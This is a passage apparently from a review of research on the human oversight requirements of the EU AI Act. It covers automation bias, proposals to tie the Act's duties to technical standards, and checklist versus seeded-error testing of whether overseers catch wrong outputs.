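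They also recognise that a provider worried about liability might design a system that encourages people to reject too much of its output, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. A law that mentions only over-reliance gives the provider little reason to avoid this.

There is a case for the Act's vague wording, because researchers still disagree about the causes and remedies of automation bias, and a fixed list of measures might suit a hospital but make no sense for a bank. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards under development should refer to the current state of research, so the duties can change with the evidence. A standard could include an expert-approved list of causes and remedies, or even require a test of the oversight arrangement, although they doubt lawmakers would want to impose such an expensive test on every high-risk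 system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with direct tests of human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that someone received training or that a stop button exists, but not that oversight works. Testing whether overseers catch wrong outputs shows whether oversight works in that setting, but it takes time and expertise that small businesses may lack, and the results may not apply elsewhere or after the next update. One solution Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest is to begin with a checklist and test people only where the checklist gives no clear answer.

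Seeded errors make such a test easier to run, since reviewers can take it during their normal work. But a regulator who learned that a bank's reviewers had caught 28 of 40 seeded errors would still have to decide whether 70 percent was good enough, because the Act sets no minimum.
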